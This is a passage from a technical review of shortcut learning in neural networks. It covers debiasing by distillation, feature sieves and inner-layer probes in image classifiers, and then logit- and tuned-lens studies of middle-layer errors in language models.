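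On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the improvement over ordinary training came from having a good teacher. Plain distillation accounts for 51.1 of the 56.0 points gained on Waterbirds and 40.3 of the 45.5 on CelebA. The weighting added more on MultiNLI, 28 points, but poor training of the baseline may explain much of that difference, because the student from plain distillation averaged only 57.3% over all the sentence pairs, compared with 81.4% for the teacher.

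The teachers were trained with Group DRO, which requires a group label for every training example. Tiwari and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose α, β, the readout's position and when to stop training. The student's training examples need no group labels, but these experiments still required someone to know the shortcut beforehand, so they don't show that DeDiER can remove a shortcut nobody has identified.

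The method also depends on the teacher being right about the examples with large weights, because a larger weight pulls the student harder towards the teacher's answer. If the teacher also mistook a waterbird on land for a landbird, the weighting would reinforce the error.

The background seems to lose most of its influence when the teacher is good. On Waterbirds, DeDiER's student scored 94.1% and 89.8% on the two groups whose background agrees with the label (bias-aligned), and 92.1% and 90.6% on the two whose background conflicts with it. Its lowest score was therefore on a bias-aligned group.

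### When a sound teacher is not enough

A student does not automatically inherit its teacher's resistance to shortcuts. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that distillation generally weakens debiasing in image classification and sentence-pair tasks. Robustness to particular biases could change considerably even when overall robustness stayed about the same. The paper also found that adding a teacher doesn't help to train a debiased model, though Tiwari and colleagues' results are mixed. Plain distillation did better than training the student directly with Group DRO on Waterbirds (84.9% against 81.1%), but worse on CelebA (84.4% against 86.4%) and CivilComments (74.0% against 77.3%).

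Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, tested an extreme case. Their teachers were networks trained on ImageNet, and the students had to learn only five kinds of wading bird. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the training images, with a different digit for each kind of bird. On the test images, the digits were random. The teachers still classified at least 97% of these images correctly, so they largely ignored the digits. The table shows the students' accuracy, where guessing would give 20%:

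| Teacher → student | Output only, digit on 50% of images | SubDistill, 50% | Output only, 100% | SubDistill, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 → smaller ResNet18 | 83.9% | 91.7% | 45.6% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet101 → MobileNetV4 | 62.7% | 92.7% | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Vision transformer → EfficientFormerV2 | 72.7% | 92.1% | 24.0% | 58.3% |

When every training image has a matching digit, a student can reproduce the teacher's output from the digit, even though the teacher used the bird. The output probabilities don't indicate which feature produced them.

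SubDistill reduces this problem by also matching inner layers. It finds the directions in the teacher's activations that matter most for the five classes and trains the student to reproduce the activations along them. But matching inner layers did not always help. With a digit on every image, three older layer-by-layer methods reached at most 31% on the second and third pairs of networks. Chormai, Müller and Montavon also helped to develop SubDistill, so an independent comparison would be useful. They chose each method's settings using validation images with random digits, which is possible only when the shortcut is known.

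If every image had a digit on it, DeDiER would have no bias-conflicting examples to give extra weight to. A method for such data has to change what the network learns from the existing examples.

### Erasing what an early layer makes easy

The feature sieve takes this approach. Tiwari and Shenoy introduced it in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, on the assumption that simple features become available in early layers and then crowd out more complex ones. Training alternates between finding such features and erasing them:

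1. Train the main network as usual. At the same time, train a readout network on one of its inner layers to predict the same labels, without letting the readout change the main network.
2. After a set number of batches, between 10 and 90, freeze the readout and the main network's upper layers.
3. Adjust the layers below the readout so that its predicted probabilities move towards being equal for all classes.
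4. Return to ordinary training.

Step 3 uses a forgetting loss. For *n* classes with readout probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ.

With two classes, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when both probabilities are 0.5. If the readout gives probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, the loss is 1.30. Reducing the loss removes whatever made the readout confident. The readout then resumes training, so it can learn to detect the feature again if the lower layers have only changed how they represent it.

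The readout is nonlinear. For the photographic benchmarks, it consisted of two to four ResNet blocks, so it could also find features that a linear probe would miss. Its depth and position determine how complex the erased features can be.

The table compares the sieve with ordinary training and with the best competing method in the paper. BAR contains photographs of six activities, such as climbing, and none of its training images break the correlation between activity and background. NICO shows animals in surroundings that are partly new at test time, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that networks trained on ImageNet misclassify. The CelebA figures cover only bias-conflicting images.

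| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best competitor | Feature sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, tuned on biased images | 35.3% | 64.4% | 65.8% |
| BAR, tuned on images with new backgrounds | 51.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| CelebA | 52.5% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| NICO | 75.9% | 88.7% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | 90.8% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 36.0% | 40.0% |

The sieve improves greatly on ordinary training on every dataset, but its lead over the best competitor on BAR and CelebA is about the size of the variation between runs. The method that beat the sieve on NICO searched for a suitable network architecture, whereas the sieve used a fixed ResNet-18. BAR is the most interesting case for unknown shortcuts because the result in the first row required neither bias-conflicting examples nor background labels. For CelebA, Tiwari and Shenoy tuned the settings for accuracy averaged over the groups, which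 requires knowing each validation image's group.

They also fitted linear probes to see what the sieve had changed. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode, especially in the upper layers, and hair colour became easier to decode. On images that stacked a handwritten digit with a photograph, the early layers of an ordinary network contained some information about the photograph, but the later layers suppressed it. With the sieve, the digit became harder to decode and the photograph easier.

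However, better decodability did not always make predictions much more accurate. In another experiment, Tiwari and Shenoy tuned the sieve to favour the photograph and then randomised the digits at test time. Accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing. On coloured digits, where the core feature was the digit's shape, the same procedure raised accuracy from 57.0% to 99.5%.

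The forgetting loss doesn't use the true label, so it penalises confident predictions whether they are right or wrong. If the core feature is simple, the sieve may erase it. In the stacked images of Murali and colleagues, for example, clothing was the core feature and was easier to learn than the photograph above it. Erasing the clothing feature would have pushed the network towards the photograph, which was the shortcut.

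Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that a simple feature can be the best predictor. To avoid losing such a feature, they choose the settings by validation accuracy and include "no forgetting" among the options, so they expect the result to be at least as good as ordinary training. This works if the shortcut fails in the validation data as it will in use, but if the validation data contain the same shortcut, keeping it may give the best score. On BAR, the sieve helped even with biased validation images, but tuning on images with new backgrounds added another 6.3 points.

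### Correcting each layer with a clean teacher

Boland and colleagues used a small set of clean data to guide a network's inner layers. In their experiments on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, they trained a teacher network on 20% of the images, without the artificial shortcut. They trained a student network on the remaining 80%, where the shortcut matched the diagnosis. The student's loss combined the usual label loss with a penalty for differences between its probes' probabilities and the teacher's. The student also had to match the teacher's final outputs.

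An ordinary diagnostic probe must not change the network. Here the researchers deliberately used the probes' outputs to change the layers below, so that the student would not become confident much earlier than a network without the shortcut. After every epoch, they refitted the student's probes while keeping the rest of the student frozen.

For chest X-rays in which the shortcut always matched the diagnosis during the student's training, the gaps in detection rate between ill patients with and without the expected shortcut value were:

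| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the shortcut | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Clean teacher, final output only | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Clean teacher, five inner layers and final output | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| No teacher, penalty on confident probes | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary, without the shortcut | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Matching only the final output left much of the reliance, as Chormai, Müller and Montavon also found. Matching five randomly chosen inner layers as well removed most of it, and matching all 17 was about as effective.

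The penalty in the fourth row is similar to the feature sieve, because it pushes every probe's probabilities towards being equal. It reduced the gaps nearly as much as the clean teacher did, but the network was worse at the medical task, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.69 to 0.76 with the teacher. Suppressing early confidence can evidently weaken a shortcut without guiding the network towards what it should use instead.

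The clean-teacher student also did well on X-rays from a different hospital, with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.76, compared with 0.74 for a network trained on the clean version of the whole dataset. When the shortcut matched the diagnosis 95% of the time, *Just Train Twice* left gaps of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.67 for the three shortcuts, compared with 0.37, 0.09 and 0.05 for the new method. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because only the new method had clean images. Boland and colleagues also used each competing method's recommended settings without tuning them to the data, and *Just Train Twice* is sensitive to when the first network stops training.

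The main practical difficulty is getting clean data. For skin lesions, a teacher trained on only 56 images reduced the gap substantially, although more data worked better. The data must be very clean if the shortcut is easy to detect. Boland and colleagues added each shortcut to a few of the ill patients' images in the teacher's data. The student did about as well as a clean network even when 15% of these images contained the moving square, but adding the noise or the fixed square to just 5% made it noticeably worse. People preparing the teacher's data should therefore remove the most obvious markings first.

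### Predicting from an earlier layer

One can stop using a network's last layers instead of retraining it. Uselis and Oh replaced everything above an inner layer with a linear classifier and kept the remaining layers frozen. When they trained the classifiers on the original biased data, the best inner layer did better than the last one on Waterbirds and CelebA. On a version of CelebA with several shortcuts, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 46.0%.

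Uselis and Oh also trained the classifiers on shifted data, in which the shortcut and the label were correlated differently than in training. This extends last-layer retraining to earlier layers. With plenty of shifted data, the choice of layer made practically no difference on Waterbirds: the last layer of features reached 93.9% and the one before it 94.0%. With at most 3% of that data, the best inner layer beat the last layer by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on the version with several shortcuts. For vision transformers on the other kinds of shift, the advantage was smaller, and in one case the inner layer did slightly worse.

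To explain the advantage, they compared how far a group's test images lie from its training images with how far its training images lie from each other. At layer *l*, their sensitivity score is

|1 − (mean squared distance between training and test images) / (mean squared distance among training images)|.

A score of zero means that new images of the group are as close to the training images as the training images are to each other. On CelebA, minority groups had much higher scores at the last layer of features than at inner layers. Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer is too specialised to the training images, possibly because it has memorised the ones from minority groups.

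The best layer varied between datasets but was always in the middle or upper part of the network, such as the fifth of eight on CelebA. At that depth, a linear classifier can already decode the core feature, and memorisation is weaker than in the last layers.

### Confident errors under large learning rates

Confident errors can also reduce a network's reliance on shortcuts without any probe. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on shortcuts. They observed this on artificial images and photographs, in networks ranging from small fully connected ones to a transformer.

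In their explanation, the network follows the shortcut early in training and misclassifies the bias-conflicting examples. A large learning rate makes the weights and output scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in these errors. The standard training loss is high for confident errors and almost zero for confident correct answers, so the bias-conflicting examples dominate each training step, as if they had been counted more heavily in the loss.

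Suppose a batch contains 95 bias-aligned examples and 5 bias-conflicting ones, and the network uses only the shortcut. If the log-odds favour the shortcut's class by 1, each correct answer has a loss of 0.31 and each error a loss of 1.31, so the five errors contribute 18% of the total loss. If the network's scores are four times as large, the losses are 0.018 and 4.02, and the errors contribute 92%. Barsbey and colleagues proved more generally that the ratio of the two groups' losses can grow faster than exponentially as the scores increase.

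In the experiments, accuracy on data without the correlation was higher when the bias-conflicting examples' share of the loss had peaked at a higher value during training. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a higher learning rate changes many other things too. Training also fails if the learning rate is too high.

If confident errors cause the correction, many such errors after one epoch may mean that the network is about to abandon the shortcut. An early-readout test at that point could therefore give a worse result for the network that ends up more robust. Barsbey and colleagues measured errors at the final output, so how an early-layer probe would behave has not been tested.

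### What does a better network prove?

DeDiER's results show that early-readout errors are useful for choosing training weights. They don't show that the original network relied on the shortcut for every example the early readout misclassified. The weights could help for other reasons, most obviously by compensating for rare classes.

Multiplying each group's size by its mean weight gives its share of the total weight. On Waterbirds, the bias-conflicting images make up 5% of the training set but receive 31% of the total weight, and the share of all waterbirds rises from 23% to 43%. On CelebA, the share of blond people rises from 15% to 47%, nearly balancing the two classes, but blond men still receive only 6% of the weight. Some of the improvement might therefore come from balancing the classes, which requires only the task labels and no readout. The choice of individual images may not matter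 much either, since Liu and colleagues found that random images from the same groups worked almost as well.

Probes are also less informative about a network after a method has trained it to change the probes' outputs. The feature sieve and the clean teacher are designed to produce low confidence in the inner layers, so that low confidence is not independent evidence that the shortcut has lost its influence. Testing accuracy on images that break the correlation between the shortcut and the label gives better evidence. Changing the shortcut in the input and checking whether the predictions change gives better evidence still.

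A control could show how much DeDiER's readout contributes. After each epoch, the experimenter would shuffle the weights among images of the same class and leave the rest of the student's training unchanged. This would keep the balance between classes but remove the link between an image's weight and its background. If worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed near 89.8%, class balance would be enough to explain the result. If it fell towards the 84.9% of plain distillation, the readout must have been identifying something more specific than membership in the rare class.

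## Does the same pattern appear in language models?

A language model can favour a wrong answer in its middle layers and correct it later, much as an image classifier can override an early error. It can also favour the right answer in its middle layers and then switch to a wrong one. Neither pattern proves that a shortcut is involved, and the results depend heavily on how researchers read a prediction from a middle layer.

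### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of activations for each token, and every layer adds its own result to that list:

*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ),

where *h*ₗ is the list that enters layer *l* and *F*ₗ is that layer's computation. After the last layer, the model normalises the final token's activations and multiplies them by an output matrix *W*ᵤ, which gives one score for every token in its vocabulary.

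The list has the same length at every layer, so one can apply this last step halfway through the model. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020 and called it the logit lens:

logit lens(*h*ₗ) = LayerNorm(*h*ₗ) *W*ᵤ.

This skips all the later layers. For a question about a film review, one could compare the scores of "positive" and "negative" at each layer.

The logit lens often fails, because layers may represent the same information in different ways and the output matrix suits only the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two models its top prediction was often just the token the model had last read, in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix *A*ₗ and constants *b*ₗ:

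tuned lens(*h*ₗ) = LayerNorm(*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ) *W*ᵤ.

They froze the model and trained the correction on general text to make the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities.

| Method | What one trains | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | None |
| Tuned lens | A correction for each layer | The model's final output |
| Linear probe as an early readout | A new classifier for each layer | The task labels |

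A probe fitted to biased labels can learn the shortcut from those labels, as Park and colleagues showed even for raw pixels. The lenses don't use the task labels, so they can't learn the shortcut from them. But a tuned lens learns to predict the output of the later layers, so it may hide an error that those layers correct.

### When earlier layers are more accurate

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models prompts containing labelled examples, followed by a new text to classify. In one version, the examples had the correct labels. In another, the researchers consistently swapped the classes, for example by labelling every positive review "negative". They applied the logit lens to every layer of 11 models.

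In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and incorrect demonstrations. After a certain depth, called the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct demonstrations but fell with incorrect ones. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

Removing GPT-J's layers after the sixteenth raised its average accuracy with wrong demonstrations from 37.4% to 47.7%. With right demonstrations, accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Removing just the late attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, raised accuracy with wrong demonstrations to 47.6%, so these heads caused most of the damage. The gain was smaller in GPT2-XL (2.7 points) and GPT-NeoX (0.9 points). Belrose and colleagues later found the same rise and fall with the tuned lens in three models on which the logit lens doesn't work.

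This resembles the overthinking that Kaya and colleagues found in image classifiers. It is the opposite of the pattern an early readout is meant to detect, because the misleading information took effect late and an early layer would not have revealed it. The information also came from the prompt, not from a biased training set, and a model that copies the labels it has been shown is arguably doing what it was prompted to do.

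### When later layers correct an error

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, studied errors that disappear before the output, mainly using 278 pairs of short texts. The texts in each pair share the same two candidate answers and differ only in a word or phrase, such as "not", that reverses the right answer. The study covered 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

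At each layer, Deng used the logit lens to calculate a margin, which here means the score of one candidate answer minus that of the other. The measure is the difference between the two texts' margins:

*D*ₗ = margin for text A − margin for text B.

In an invented example, text A says that a valve is open, text B says that it is not open, and the candidates are "open" and "closed". If the final margins are 4 and −3, *D* is 7 and the model distinguishes the texts correctly. If the margins at a middle layer are 1.0 and 1.6, *D* is −0.6, so the model there favours "open" more strongly for the valve that is not open. Deng calls the largest such wrong-way value between 25% and 90% of the model's depth the "wrong-dip". Because it is the largest value over many layers, some pairs will show a dip by chance.

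To check that the dip was not just a product of the lens, Deng copied middle-layer activations into a neutral prompt and let the model continue from there. The transplanted activations pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The final outputs were still right on at least 97% of the pairs in every model, so ordinary testing would have missed the dip.

If the last layers correct these errors, weakening those layers should mainly harm the pairs with large dips. Deng scaled down what the last 15% of layers add to the activations, then compared the third of pairs with the largest dips to the third with the smallest. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answer flipped for 11.0% of the high-dip pairs and none of the low-dip pairs. In a second set of 200 pairs, which tested role binding (who did what to whom), it flipped for 29.3% of the high-dip pairs and 3.4% of the low-dip pairs. These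 percentages would fit 17 and 2 pairs out of 58, so this large contrast rests on few cases. Most high-dip pairs kept their right answer, which suggests that much of the correction happens before the last layers.

The dip is not just a sign that an answer is fragile. It did not predict which answers changed when Deng stored the weights with only 3 bits each, which adds small errors throughout the network, and it was almost unrelated to whether an answer changed when Deng altered the text before the question.

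Fine-tuning can make the dip worse without lowering accuracy. When Deng trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the right answers alone, accuracy on new examples reached 100%, but the dip measured by transplants grew from 0.129 to 0.360. Adding a penalty on wrong preferences in the middle layers gave the same accuracy and shrank the dip to 0.043.

Most of these results come from a single training run and short, artificial texts. When the models answered freely about 96 stories that were more natural, the link between dips and flipped answers was not statistically significant. It became significant when Deng compared the probabilities of whole answer phrases instead.

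### The lens can exaggerate the error

The choice of measurement method can change the conclusion. In Llama-3-8B, the average dip was 0.72 when measured with the logit lens but only 0.023, about thirty times smaller, when measured by transplanting activations. In the Qwen model of similar size, the dip measured by transplanting activations was about 0.30. Someone using only the logit lens would have concluded that Llama had a large hidden error, when it had hardly any.

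The tuned lens has its own problem, because its results can depend on the text used to train it. The dip shrank when Deng trained a lens on texts like those in the test, but returned when Deng trained it on general text. Presumably the first lens had learned to make the same correction as the later layers. Researchers doing this kind of study should therefore train the lens on text unlike the test texts and confirm any surprising result with an intervention.

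### Is a wrong middle layer a shortcut?

A wrong preference in a middle layer counts as a shortcut only if a surface cue causes it, and testing that requires changing the cue while keeping the right answer the same. In Deng's pairs, the word that changes also reverses the right answer. The subtraction also cancels any influence that the two texts share, such as that of a word that appears in both. So a dip shows that the model has handled the changed word wrongly up to that point, but not that it is following a shortcut.

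Wrong answers in the middle layers can have simpler causes. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in English text, compared with about a third of the final predictions. When the task was to label a text positive or negative, "positive" ranked first on average until the last layer. A middle-layer reading would therefore be wrong on most negative texts, whatever words they contained. Comparing same-label texts with and without the suspected cue removes the effect of such a default.

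The lens may also read a layer where a word that changes the answer, such as "not", has not yet affected the final token. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". The models repeated the original answer, here "Madrid", in 37–71% of the cases they had answered correctly without the negation. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. In the open model Gemma 3-12B, the effect of "not" reached the final token mostly in layers 22 to 25. A lens on an earlier layer might well show "Madrid" even when the model goes on to answer correctly.

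In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) did hold the answer constant. They wrote families of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and used a computer algebra system to prove that the detail cannot affect the answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of an object and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, 36 joules, every time, but its probability for that answer was 2.8 times lower with a floor of 80 square metres than with one of 10. An irrelevant detail lowered the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65 in half of the 140 families for Qwen and in 23% for Llama-3.1-8B.

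This is reliance in the strict sense, since only the detail changed. It is less clear whether such details are shortcuts, because nobody has shown that they predict answers in the training data. The effects were largest when an irrelevant number almost matched the right answer.

A linear probe that predicted which families were sensitive worked best at layer 18 of 28, and switching off four attention heads at layer 16 cancelled the sensitivity in a set of 20 families, so this was not an early-layer effect either. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a DeepSeek model. The probe was trained to predict sensitivity rather than the answer to the problem, so it was not an early readout.

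### A test with negation words

MultiNLI, with its sentence pairs labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction, is a natural place to try the early-readout test on text. Sagawa and colleagues divided the examples by label and by whether they contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", and Liu and colleagues specify that the word must appear in the second sentence. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) lists the training examples in each group:

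| Label | With a negation word | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 (76%) | 57,498 (30%) |
| Neutral | 1,992 (14%) | 66,630 (35%) |
| Entailment | 1,521 (10%) | 67,376 (35%) |

The percentages show how the labels divide within each column. The cue is informative only when it is present, and it is present in 7% of the examples. A classifier that used only this cue would be right 38% of the time, barely better than chance, whereas one that used only the background on Waterbirds would be right 95% of the time.

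This makes the confidence margin much more important than on Waterbirds. Suppose a perfectly calibrated probe used only the negation words. It would make about 127,600 errors on the training set, and only 3,513 of them, or 3%, would be neutral or entailed examples with a negation word. But its margin would be 0.62 on those and 0.004 on all the other errors, so even a low threshold would separate the two groups perfectly. A real probe would also use other words and produce other confident errors.

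The test could run as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on MultiNLI and freeze it.
2. Fit a linear probe for the three labels at several layers and score held-out examples.
3. At each layer, check whether the confident "contradiction" errors gather on neutral and entailed examples with a negation word.
4. Write pairs of second sentences that have the same meaning, one with a negation word and one without.
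5. Measure how much the negation word raises the log-odds of "contradiction" at each layer and at the final output.

For example, the first sentence might be "Everyone left the office at noon and stayed away all day." Both "Nobody was in the office at three" and "The office was empty at three" follow from it. Suppose the log-odds of "contradiction" are 2.0 higher for the "Nobody" version at an early layer. If the difference is only 0.1 at the output, later layers have overridden the cue. If it is still 1.5, the model relies on the cue. Pairs that differ in wording but not in negation would show how much of the difference is due to rephrasing alone.

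Reading the same layers with a lens would help interpret the result. If the probe responds to negation words but the lens and the final output don't, the probe may have learned the cue from its own training labels. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) notes that ordinary models tend to do worst on neutral examples with negation words, which is a reason to expect some reliance on those words at the output.

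### Where surface cues take effect

Experiments with other cues suggest that a cue can be available in an early layer long before it affects the answer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews so that one name always came with a positive label and another with a negative one. Although the names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the name associated with the wrong label lowered the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, by 33 points on average.

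Eshuijs and colleagues then replaced activations one component at a time to trace the effect. The first layer retrieved information about the name at the name's position, and attention heads in the last layers carried it to the final token, where the model gives its answer. Switching off those heads reduced the loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6. They call the model's decisions premature because it settles on a label before it has processed the whole review, not because it decides in an early layer. A probe on an early layer might find the cue at the name's position but miss it at the final token.

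Language models can also mishandle negation in their later layers. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the right completion only 45–58% of the time. Accuracy rose to 64–69% when the researchers stopped attention heads from bringing in information from earlier words, starting at a chosen middle layer. Reading the answer from an inner layer with the logit lens gave 54–62%. The last two ranges are somewhat optimistic because the layer was chosen for working best on the same sentences.

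In Deng's models, the later layers corrected errors in the middle layers, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' study the later layers introduced errors. The choice of examples probably explains part of the difference. Deng's models answered nearly every pair correctly, so any error inside them had to be corrected before the output. Zhou and colleagues used sentences that the models often got wrong, which allowed more cases where late layers introduced the error. Neither study shows which pattern is more common in ordinary use.

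*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that shared many of its words but meant something else. At all depths, the activations for the original were often closer to those for the sentence with the shared words. This error was most common around the middle of the models and less common in later layers. Linear probes identified individual words best in the earliest layers and much less well in the middle, so the layers where words were easiest to decode were not the ones where shared words misled most.

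Decodability is a poor measure of reliance in text models too. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) examined models trained to ignore the overlap between two sentences. These models did better than ordinary ones on examples where the overlap was misleading, yet probes could extract the overlap more easily from their activations.

### How much has been tested on language models?

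Baldock and colleagues found that image classifiers tend to learn images with a greater prediction depth later in training, and this finding has held up fairly well in language models. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to measure prediction depth in Pythia 12B and found the same relation on all 11 tasks for which they report it, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66.

The central claim has been tested much less. No published study seems to have fitted early probes to task labels in a large language model and measured how many of their confident errors fall on bias-conflicting examples. Tiwari and colleagues used early readouts on text in DeDiER, but only with DistilBERT, a small model by current standards. The improved accuracy also isn't enough to tell which examples the readout got wrong.

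Reading inner layers also requires access to a model's weights, so the layer-by-layer results here all come from open models, none with more than 32 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues could report only the final answers for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.
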